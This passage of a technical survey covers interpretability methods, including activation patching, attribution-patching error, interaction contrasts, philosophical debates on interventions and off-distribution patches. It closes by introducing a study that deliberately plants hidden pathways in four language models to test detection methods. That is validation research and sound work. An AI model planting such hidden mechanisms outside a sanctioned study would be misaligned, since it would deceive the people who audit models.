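where "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0 and γ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those.

A negative slope can look like a backup switching on. If own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in an ordinary run, where λ is 1, so it opposes the verdict. When an ablation brings λ to 0, the component contributes 1. Someone who compared only these two runs might conclude that the component had changed its role, although own and γ are the same in both. If γ were −1 instead, the contribution would be 0 in the ordinary run and 1 after the ablation, like the backup that Gong and colleagues say can be hidden in the intact network.

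Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested doses of ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of each component's range of response. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. This is some evidence for interpolating between measured values and against extrapolating past them. The additive formula for position and name in GPT-2 small is therefore safer to use at a position score of 0.5 than at a score of 4. But the study covered only one task, at one output position, and only components selected for the vocabulary associated with them.

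### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the readout changes with each activation. If M is the readout, a the activation and δ the change to it, the estimate is ∇M(a)·δ, or slope times distance.

The estimate is exact if the readout changes along a straight line. If M(a) = a + a², the slope at 0 is 1. For a move from 0 to 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 and the true effect is 0.11, but for a move from 0 to 1 the estimate is 1 and the true effect is 2. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

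½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. In the example the first term is δ² and the remainder is zero.

Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7.4% to 68.7% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11), part of the indirect-object circuit, by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Most of the error came from non-linear computation later in the network, so correcting only for the component's own non-linear function does not work.

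Computing the Hessian term takes one more backward pass through the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the term reduced the error for indirect objects from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, though five steps reduced it to 18.0%. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error only from 68.7% to 64.4%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng, instead patches 256 neurons per layer exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

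Even exact effects for every single site would miss interactions between sites. If two sites change by δ₁ and δ₂, the joint effect includes a term δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, which is zero whenever only one of them changes. Zhang and Wang do not measure these terms, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far a component's effect depends on everything else. They run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, and also patch the component's output from each run into the other. Write Y(clean, corrupted) for the readout when the prompt is clean but the component's output comes from the corrupted run, and similarly for the other cases. The interaction is then

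Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

A component's effect can differ between the clean and corrupted runs, as it does for L9H9, one of GPT-2 small's Name Movers. Restoring the head's clean output in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting its output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first among the model's 144 heads on the first test and 12th on the second.

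Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. The two tests therefore give similar results when the prompts differ only slightly. For subject-verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, their rankings of GPT-2 small's heads are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For indirect objects, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

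Interactions also tend to be small in the artificial transformers that researchers often use to test their methods. Of 129 such models, 99 had essentially no interactions. A method that works well on these models may therefore do worse on a real language model.

Groups of heads can interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the heads outside the circuit lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then favoured the wrong name.

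The heads called "backup" heads also behave quite differently from one another. L11H2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 when the Name Movers are removed. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present.

### The states that patching can reach

Kadu and colleagues show that researchers can work out some of an experiment's limits before they look at any output. Suppose that site A feeds site B, and that a single number, a or b, summarises each site's output. In the clean run both are 0. If someone changes A, B recomputes to 0.5a. Now compare two hypotheses about how the readout depends on the sites:

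f = a + b

g = a + b + 2a(b − 0.5a)

According to f, the two sites have separate effects that add up. According to g, the effect of B also depends on A.

| Intervention | State (a, b) | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1, B recomputes | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B set to 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both set to 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| A set to 1, B held at 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

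The hypotheses agree in the first three rows, and they would agree for any other value patched into A or B alone. Patching only B leaves a at 0, and patching only A makes b equal to 0.5a, so the extra term in g is zero in both cases. The last two rows separate the hypotheses because they contain states that single-site patching never produces.

The same holds for any connection that is affine, meaning that B recomputes along a straight line b = ma + c. If a₀ is A's clean value, single-site patching reaches only the lines a = a₀ and b = ma + c. The term

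(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both, because its first factor is zero on one line and its second factor on the other. Single-site evidence therefore cannot detect this term, however large the number that multiplies it.

Kadu and colleagues define an experiment's reachable set as the states it produces, and a mechanism hypothesis as a function that predicts the readout from the state. Two algorithms that make the same predictions therefore count as one hypothesis. The blind space is the set of all differences between hypotheses that are zero at every reachable state. Researchers must specify in advance which functions they will consider, because an unrestricted function could fit every tested state and take any value elsewhere. The results here are for polynomials. A polynomial's degree is the highest total power in any of its terms.

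| How A's output reaches B | Lowest degree of a term that single-site patching can miss |
|---|---|
| Affine | 2 |
| Normalisation (rescaling to a standard size) | 5 |
| Softmax or gate | None of any degree |

The reason lies in the shape of the curve along which B recomputes. An undetectable term must be zero on that curve and also when a = a₀. A straight line needs one factor of degree 1, and a − a₀ adds another, which makes 2. For normalisation, b has the form β + ωa/√(κa² + ε), where the Greek letters are constants. Removing the square root gives

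(b − β)²(κa² + ε) − ω²a² = 0,

which has degree 4, and the extra factor makes 5. Softmax, which attention heads use to turn scores into weights, involves exponentials, and no polynomial except zero itself vanishes all along its curve. These theorems assume that the experimenter can test every value on an idealised connection. With a limited number of tests, some polynomial of high enough degree always escapes.

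For affine connections, we can count how much single-site patching leaves undetermined. A polynomial in a and b of degree at most 3 has 10 coefficients. Along a single line it becomes a cubic in one variable, which four numbers determine. Two lines give eight numbers, but only seven are independent because the lines cross at the clean state. This leaves 3 of 10 dimensions undetermined, or 30.0%. With five sites, a cubic has 56 coefficients and single-site patching determines only 16 dimensions, which leaves 40 of 56, or 71.4%. A full grid of joint patches with four values per site would determine them all.

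Changing A while holding B at its clean value b₀ also fails to detect the term (a − a₀)(b − b₀). But in the example, this experiment distinguishes f from g, as the last row of the first table shows. Running both kinds of experiment, one that lets B recompute and one that holds it fixed, reduces the undetermined part of the two-site cubic from three dimensions to one, provided m is not zero.

Kadu and colleagues recorded 185 runs from three real networks, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers as the two sites. B's recomputed values scattered around a line instead of lying exactly on it, so any cubic term would have had some effect under single-site patching. However, single-site patching often gave only weak evidence about the interaction. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of the term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) was more than ten times larger under joint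 patching than under single-site patching. Some randomly chosen terms also reach ratios near ten, but in 180 runs this term had a higher ratio than 95% of them. These figures indicate how detectable such an interaction would be, but do not show that the networks contain one.

### Testing whether an effect carries over

To find out whether B's effect changes when A does, Kadu and colleagues measure it in both settings. Let u and v be replacement outputs for A and B, and let 0 stand for a site's clean output. The four-point contrast is

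T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

The first two terms give B's effect after A has changed, and the last two subtract its effect when A is clean. In the example, f gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and g gives 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2. Ordinary patching supplies only the last two terms. To get the other two, the experimenter has to set both sites in extra runs, but does not have to summarize each site as a single number.

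In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, A was one of four S-Inhibition heads and B was one of three Name Movers. On three prompts, 31 runs passed the researchers' checks, and each run included 256 combinations of replacement outputs. The median root mean square of T across runs was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Single combinations could be much worse. The largest contrast in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

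The researchers then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. All eight templates met both criteria for a small contrast. The first criterion was a limit of 0.10 logits, which is lenient because the original median was about 0.007. The second was a limit of 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effects, including values extrapolated beyond natural ones. In the first experiment, that range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so this limit allows a contrast of roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

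A third criterion, a comparison with control heads, was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition heads with early heads that have no known role in the task. Only 111 of 268 control runs produced a contrast more than ten times the numerical noise, compared with all 281 runs for the published heads. They therefore do not claim that the published heads interact more strongly than the controls. They still classify the whole result as exploratory under their preregistered rules.

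The researchers could not have predicted the small contrast from single-site data. A cubic model fitted to those data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010. Assuming additivity would have worked well here, but the researchers needed joint patches to show that.

The result supports the common practice of measuring a Name Mover's effect and reusing the figure after an S-Inhibition head has changed. The figure will usually be close, as long as the Name Mover's output is set by hand. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, however, S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they write. Setting the output by hand bypasses that route, so the small contrast doesn't measure the route's effect.

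The contrast also covers only one change elsewhere in the network at a time. L9H9, whose effect was 2.575 in corrupted runs and 0.294 in clean ones, is one of the three Name Movers that Kadu and colleagues tested. The two findings are compatible because Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed everything that bypasses the head, while Kadu and colleagues changed a single S-Inhibition head.

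## Whether loops and part-whole relations break the interventionist test

Kadu and colleagues could set an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover separately because the S-Inhibition head comes earlier in the network and neither head is part of the other. Interventionists usually assume that causal graphs have no loops and that an experimenter can change one variable while holding the others fixed. Feedback seems to rule out a graph without loops, and nobody can change a whole while holding all of its parts fixed.

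### Writing loops out in time

A single run of a transformer has no loops, because each layer takes input only from earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes this property in its definition of a circuit as a piece of the model's "directed acyclic computational graph". This holds even for BERT, in which every word can influence every other. What BERT computes for "keys" in layer 5 affects "man" in layer 6, and what it computes for "man" in layer 5 affects "keys" in layer 6, but these are four different variables. A loop appears only if someone treats the representation of "keys" as one variable across all layers.

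A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and computes each new state from the old state and the current input, for example by the rule "new h = 0.5h + x". If h is a single variable, it is a cause of itself. Researchers remove this loop by unrolling the network, giving the state at each step its own variable, so that hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, the philosophers Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) recommend treating feedback in living things the same way, as something to understand "sequentially in time".

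The drawback is that "the state" no longer refers to a single variable. If x is always 1 and h starts at 0, the state is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 after the first four steps, and it approaches 2. If someone sets only h₂ to 4, the next two states are 3 and 2.5, and the effect of the edit halves at every step. If someone sets the state to 4 at every step, it stays at 4. Both are interventions on "the state", so anyone making a claim about what the state does has to specify which steps the claim covers.

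Language models generate text in a similar loop. The model runs once for each new token, and the token it picks is added to the input for the next run. Unrolling again gives a graph without loops, but an edit can now affect later steps through the text. Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring token and the only candidates are "Mary" and "John". A patch that lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 0.1 leaves the text unchanged, but one that lowers it to −0.1 puts "John" into the sentence and therefore into the input for every later run.

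Measurements of the model's behaviour a few sentences later therefore capture a total effect, which includes the model's reaction to its own altered text. A researcher can remove that reaction by forcing the same tokens in the edited and unedited runs. Any remaining difference must have passed through the activations that later positions read from earlier ones. Steering makes the problem worse, because adding a vector at each of 200 tokens amounts to 200 interventions, and the later ones act on text that the earlier ones may have changed.

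### What a cyclic model allows

Tracking every adjustment isn't always convenient, so economists say that price depends on demand and demand on price. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) point out in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* that the process behind such a system has no loops over time, and that the loops arise when someone approximates the process or describes only the equilibrium where it settles. In their theory of models with loops, an intervention still replaces a variable's equation with a constant.

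A deterministic model without loops has exactly one solution under any intervention, but a model with loops may have many or none. In one of their examples, X = Y and Y = X, which any two equal numbers satisfy. If the first equation is X = Y + 1 instead, no numbers satisfy both.

With loops, an intervention can also destroy a solution that was there before. This is a simplified version of another of their examples:

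A = B + C + 1, B = −C, C = A.

B cancels C in the first equation, so A = 1, C = 1 and B = −1. Setting B to 1 gives A = C + 2, which contradicts C = A. Setting C to 1 as well removes the contradiction and gives A = 3. Setting B to −1, the value it already had, leaves only the requirement that A = C, so A could be any number. Writing a site's own value back into it changes nothing in a network without loops, but here it removes the only constraint that kept A at 1. Holding a variable fixed, which is how interventionists test for direct causes, can therefore disrupt a cyclic model.

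Bongers and colleagues define a class of "simple" models that avoid these problems. A model is simple if, for every group of its variables, the group's equations have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take. All loop-free models are simple, and so are some with loops, such as X = 0.5Y + 1 and Y = 0.5X. Setting variables in a simple model to constants produces another simple model, and we can read a simple model's arrows causally in the usual way. The interventionist test therefore needs each intervention to have a definite outcome, and only some models with loops fail to provide one.

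### Networks defined by an equilibrium

Equilibrium networks are the hard case because the loop is part of the network's definition. The activation z is a vector that solves z = f(z, x), where x is the input. A numerical solver finds it, typically by improving on an initial guess. For example, z = tanh(2z + x) has three solutions when x is 0, which are 0, about 0.96 and about −0.96. The solver and the initial guess determine which one the network uses.

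Unrolling the solver's steps would give an explanation that is about the solver at least as much as the network, because two solvers may reach the same z by different steps. Patching is awkward too, because overwriting all of z bypasses the equation, while overwriting one coordinate means the others have to settle into a new equilibrium, and there may be none or several.

These problems go away if f always brings two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. There is then exactly one equilibrium, even when a researcher fixes some coordinates, so the network is simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues. Without such a guarantee, it would be unclear what a patch had done unless the researcher also reported the solver and its starting guess.

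Causal abstraction can handle loops in principle. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow causal models to contain loops, and they also allow models with no solution. They show that abstraction can create loops, using the example of bubble sort, which orders a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Starting from 3, 2, 1, the first pass gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 2, 3, after which nothing changes. Before abstraction, the model has a separate variable for each position after each pass, so it has no loops.

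They then merge the variables for each position into a single variable that holds the position's whole history. The first position's history is 2, 1, 1 and so on, and the second's is 1, 2, 2 and so on. Each history now depends on the other, because the 1 that arrives in the first position comes from the second, and the 2 that arrives in the second comes from the first. So a loop in a high-level model doesn't show that the system it describes has a loop.

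Other results in this field do need loop-free models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that causal abstraction becomes trivial if alignment maps can be anything, but it defines an algorithm as a graph without loops and leaves cyclic models to future work. The theorem covers a forward pass but leaves open whether the same result holds for equilibrium networks.

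### Changing the part and changing the whole

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head. To find out whether the neuron ALML is part of the mechanism, neuroscientists can disable it and see whether the worm still reverses, or touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) turned this practice into mutual manipulability, an account of what makes something a component. On this account, a part of a system is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if intervening on the part can change the behaviour and intervening on the behaviour can change the part.

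Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the second kind of intervention is impossible. Under Woodward's condition M2, an intervention on the worm's reversing must not affect the neuron by a route that bypasses the reversing. But the neuron's firing is part of the reversing, and a whole doesn't cause its own parts. (Craver, Glennan and Povich quote David Lewis's observation that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half.) An intervention that changes both the reversing and the neuron's firing must therefore reach the neuron by a separate route, which M2 forbids.

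How much this matters for a circuit depends on what "behaviour" means. If it means GPT-2 small's logit difference, the S-Inhibition heads come before it, and patching them is an ordinary test of cause and effect. If it means the whole process of choosing a name, from sentence to logits, then what the heads do is part of the behaviour and cannot also cause it. The obvious way to intervene on that whole process is to supply a different sentence, which also changes what the heads do.

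In a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects that the critics judge Craver by Woodward's definition of an intervention, although Craver wrote a different one for parts and wholes. Beate Krickel replies in the comments that Craver's definition may not help. Woodward later allowed an intervention to change a variable together with whatever that variable consists of. To use this allowance, though, a researcher must already know that the neuron is a component, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

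Two variables can also be hard to change separately when neither is part of the other. *Intervening on time derivatives* (Friend, 2021) gives the example of a speed gun, which responds to a car's velocity but not its position. Pressing the accelerator changes both velocity and position. An experimenter could compensate by starting the car further back, so that it is in the same place when the gun takes its reading. Woodward's conditions exclude this pair of adjustments because one depends on the other. Friend would accept them if, among the targeted variables, only the one under test changes.

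The same offsetting works for the two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart. If a researcher adds 2 units along the first direction and subtracts 1 along the second, the first reading rises by 1.5 and the second does not change.

Friend's proposal cannot rescue mutual manipulability, because no set of adjustments will change a whole while all its parts stay the same. The proposal does allow changing one part while holding the whole fixed. Friend imagines a juror whose anxiety depends both on the juror's own vote and on the jury's verdict. If changing that vote would change the verdict, another juror has to switch the other way so that the effect of the vote alone can be tested.

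### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues now agree that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts. They redescribe the worm's behaviour as a process that begins with an input, the touch, and ends with an output, the backward movement. A component is whatever lies causally between the two. To establish that something is a component, they ask for these results:

- If the experimenter supplies the input but suppresses the component, the output changes.
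- If the experimenter stimulates the component, the output occurs.
- If the experimenter supplies the input and the output occurs, the component is active.

The component's activity must also be of the same kind in each experiment, with values in overlapping ranges. For example, enough stimulation can kill the ALML neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot, so we can't learn anything from the neuron's death about how the worm responds to a hair.

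The matching condition can rule out some interventions on continuous activations. Setting a site to zero may put it far outside the range that any relevant sentence produces, as with the dose of −29 in the earlier example. A patch from another natural sentence meets the condition at that site because an input produced the copied value.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the experiments can succeed even when no influence ever passes from input to output through the component. Their counterexample has a second route from input to output and three possible background conditions:

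| Background | Does the input affect the component? | Does the component affect the output? | Experiment that succeeds here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Suppressing the component |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulating the component |
| 3 | Yes | No | Observing the component |

Someone who ran each experiment in a different background would get all three results, with matching values, and wrongly conclude that the component carries the input's influence.

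This could easily happen with a language model, where the background is the rest of the prompt. A researcher might record a head's activity on one set of sentences and ablate the head on another. Patching between two inputs avoids the error if they share the same background. In backgrounds 1 and 2, the component has the same value for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing. In background 3, the values differ but the component doesn't affect the output, so the patch correctly shows no effect there either. But if the inputs come from different backgrounds, the copied value may differ for reasons unrelated to the input of interest, and the false result can occur again. This is a good reason to use pairs of prompts that differ only in the property under study.

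Another complaint is that matched experiments can confirm components but can't rule anything out. Craver used the older account to exclude the increase in blood flow that brain scanners detect, on the grounds that people could perform the task without it. The new test can't support that conclusion, because even a real component can fail it. Someone with two healthy kidneys can lose one without any change in the fluid balance that both regulate. GPT-2 small's Name Movers can fail the test in the same way because they also have backups.

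A bicycle's bottom bracket fails the test for a different reason. It holds the spindle between the pedals, and the bicycle won't work without it, but pedalling doesn't change it and nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating it. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity and road friction would then count too, unless components must be parts of the bicycle, a requirement the new account had dropped.

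A network's weights are like the bracket, since the input doesn't change them during a run. The dilemma seems less serious here because the program lists everything that belongs to the network, so we can count the weights as parts without also counting the data centre's electricity supply.

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory turns the original problem into an advantage. A set of parts makes up a behaviour if every cause of the behaviour also changes at least one member of the set, no member is superfluous, and this remains true as researchers consider further causes. Both kidneys qualify, since each belongs to some such set. But researchers can gain confidence in the last condition only by trying and failing to change the behaviour without changing any member of the set, and in a neural network there are infinitely many edits to try.

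They also say that matched experiments turn the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* similarly concludes that the new account reduces the relation to causal mediation, in which one variable carries the influence of another. This is a serious loss for philosophers who wanted a separate, non-causal kind of explanation, but it matters much less to interpretability researchers, who use patching to measure mediation.

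### Two models instead of one graph

Causal abstraction keeps the part and the whole in separate models. In the small network for the same-or-different task, the algorithm's variable B₁ corresponds to two units. No single graph contains both B₁ and the units, so there is no arrow between them and nobody has to change B₁ while holding the units fixed. Researchers work out each intervention's effects within its own model before comparing them, so Baumgartner and Casini's objection doesn't arise.

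Krickel's worry about circularity still applies in a milder form. A researcher must first decide which units stand for B₁ to carry out the network's version of "set B₁ to 1". But that choice is only a hypothesis, and the experiment can refute it, as it did for the network that finds the larger of two numbers.

A successful abstraction can also leave out components of the mechanism. The algorithm omits the second layer of the same-or-different network, but setting that whole layer to zero would make the output 0 for every input, so the network would always answer "alike". A researcher who wants to know everything the answer depends on still has to intervene on the second layer.

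## Whether unnatural states reveal the natural mechanism

Researchers can set a network's activations to many values that no natural input would produce, such as the 5 and 5 in the first two units of the small same-or-different network. Such a state is called off-distribution. Woodward's conditions do not exclude interventions that create off-distribution states, because the conditions concern how a variable gets its value, not whether that value is normal.

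An intervention can produce the output the researcher predicted and still be poor evidence of how the network normally produces it. The intervention may create an off-distribution state that triggers a hidden pathway, which is later computation that natural inputs with the same output do not use.

### A direction that succeeds for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a simple network that takes one number x and has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x, and only the third unit passes the input on. They call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

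Suppose that the network runs on x = 1 and a researcher copies in part of the hidden state from a run on x = 5:

| What the researcher copies | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines the first two units equally. The two natural states are 4/√2 apart along it, so the patch adds 2 to each of these units. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third unit. That distance comes entirely from the disconnected unit, but the patch changes the output only through the dormant unit. Patching either of these units alone does not change the output.

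Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Layer 8's feedforward network lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which supply the position of the subject's name, and the Name Movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found that this network contributes little to the task. The network has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on its output.

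The researchers used DAS to learn one direction for position in these hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch lowered the logit difference on sentences with new names and templates. A fall of more than 100% means the patched model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

| What the researchers copied | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
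|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(Later layers together read every direction of the residual stream, so there the researchers counted as inert whatever the three Name Movers ignore when choosing where to attend.)

The three results roughly agree in the residual stream. In the feedforward layer, the learned direction has a large effect, even though replacing the whole layer shifts the output slightly toward the correct name. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its inert part is removed.

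Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. A feedforward layer reads the residual stream, so its hidden units vary with any information in the stream, whether or not the layer uses it. Its output weights can also write in nearly any direction, including the one that later heads read. Most feedforward layers between two communicating components should therefore contain a direction with both properties.

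Makelov and colleagues found more examples in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along one learned direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the direction's inert part, and patching the whole layer did very little. This may explain why, as Peter Hase and colleagues had found, a small change to one layer's weights can replace a fact even when the fact does not seem to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 such an edit is nearly equivalent to changing the activation along one direction, and that this change also depends on an inert part. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the layer stored the fact.

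### Whether "illusion" is the right word

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them developed. They argue that a representation can lie partly in directions that don't affect later layers and still be faithful to the network's computation. The earlier weights determine how activations vary between inputs, and this variation need not be confined to directions that affect later layers.

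They test the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees passes on the signal, by removing the inert part of its direction. Only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so the unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the effective part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The unit's direction therefore keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

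The same calculation gives 40% for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Makelov and colleagues rescale the effective part to length 1 before patching, which leaves both directions with their full effect. Neither version can identify the right direction here, because the output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden state affects it. The test is more informative for a layer with 768 outputs. But Wu and colleagues are right that having a large part with no effect on the output does not by itself discredit a direction.

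Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy example depends on the choice of coordinates. The hidden state can be rotated so that the combined direction takes over the third unit's role while the network still computes the same function. But they argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as a feedforward layer and the residual stream. They think this would make explanations worse, because researchers have found that different components do different jobs.

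They also acknowledge that the feedforward layer might represent position in two directions whose effects normally cancel. Replacing the whole layer's output would change both and have no effect, while patching only one would stop them from cancelling. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. That result is good evidence against treating such directions as something the layer has learned.

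Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental results weak. Patching along the learned direction in the feedforward layers made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas their own study of Alpaca reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 85%. They interpret the low figure as failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with effects of this size would together reverse the model's choice.

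A researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected this direction, while one who looked at average logit differences might have accepted it. Replacing the whole layer would have given either of them reason to doubt it, whatever they thought of inert parts. This test is incomplete, though. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that in the toy network the combined direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state. In GPT-2 small, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

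### Harmless and harmful departures

Natural states of the toy network always have the form (x, 0, x), so (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) are both off-distribution. A rule against all off-distribution states would therefore exclude the good patch as well as the bad one.

Rejecting every intervention that produces an unnatural state would exclude many ordinary experiments, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost state with the second coordinate of the topmost state gives a state r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. The researchers prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes contain every state made by combining coordinates in this way.

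Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS. Each method produced a set of states that differed from the natural ones more than a comparison set of natural states did. They stress that this difference does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

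Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the later computation gives the same result with or without it. The state (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the disconnected unit, so the difference is harmless. The state (3, 2, 1) also gives the same output as (5, 0, 5), so by this definition it is harmless to claims about the output as a whole, but it can still mislead someone who wants to know which unit passes on the signal. They allow for this because they hold that harm depends on the claim an experiment is meant to support.

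Their main example of a harmful departure is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, each a list of four numbers. The average class A state minus the average class B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B state should move it into class A.

| State | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Sum |
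|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds with both B₁ and B₂. With B₂, it works through the first unit, as A₁ does. With B₁, it works only through the third unit, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is inactive on every natural state. The edit activates this unit by making h₄ negative, which never happens naturally. So the same vector can work by a natural route on one input and through an otherwise inactive pathway on another, and a 100% success rate does not distinguish the two cases.

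An edit can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When this number is 0.5, the edited B₁ still counts as A. When it is 0.9, the network outputs C, which it would not do without the edit. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss the damage, and testing every context is impossible in practice.

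To reduce the risk, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. The hypothesised algorithm specifies which values its variables should have after a patch, and the penalty increases with the patched state's distance from the average of natural activations that have those values. In an experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

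In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment using only a modified form of the penalty. The distance between the patched and natural distributions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA stayed above 99%. Across 30 trained alignments, those with smaller distances tended to do better on classes left out of training. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for recognising harmful departures from the natural distribution.

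### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so methods for detecting them can't be checked. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

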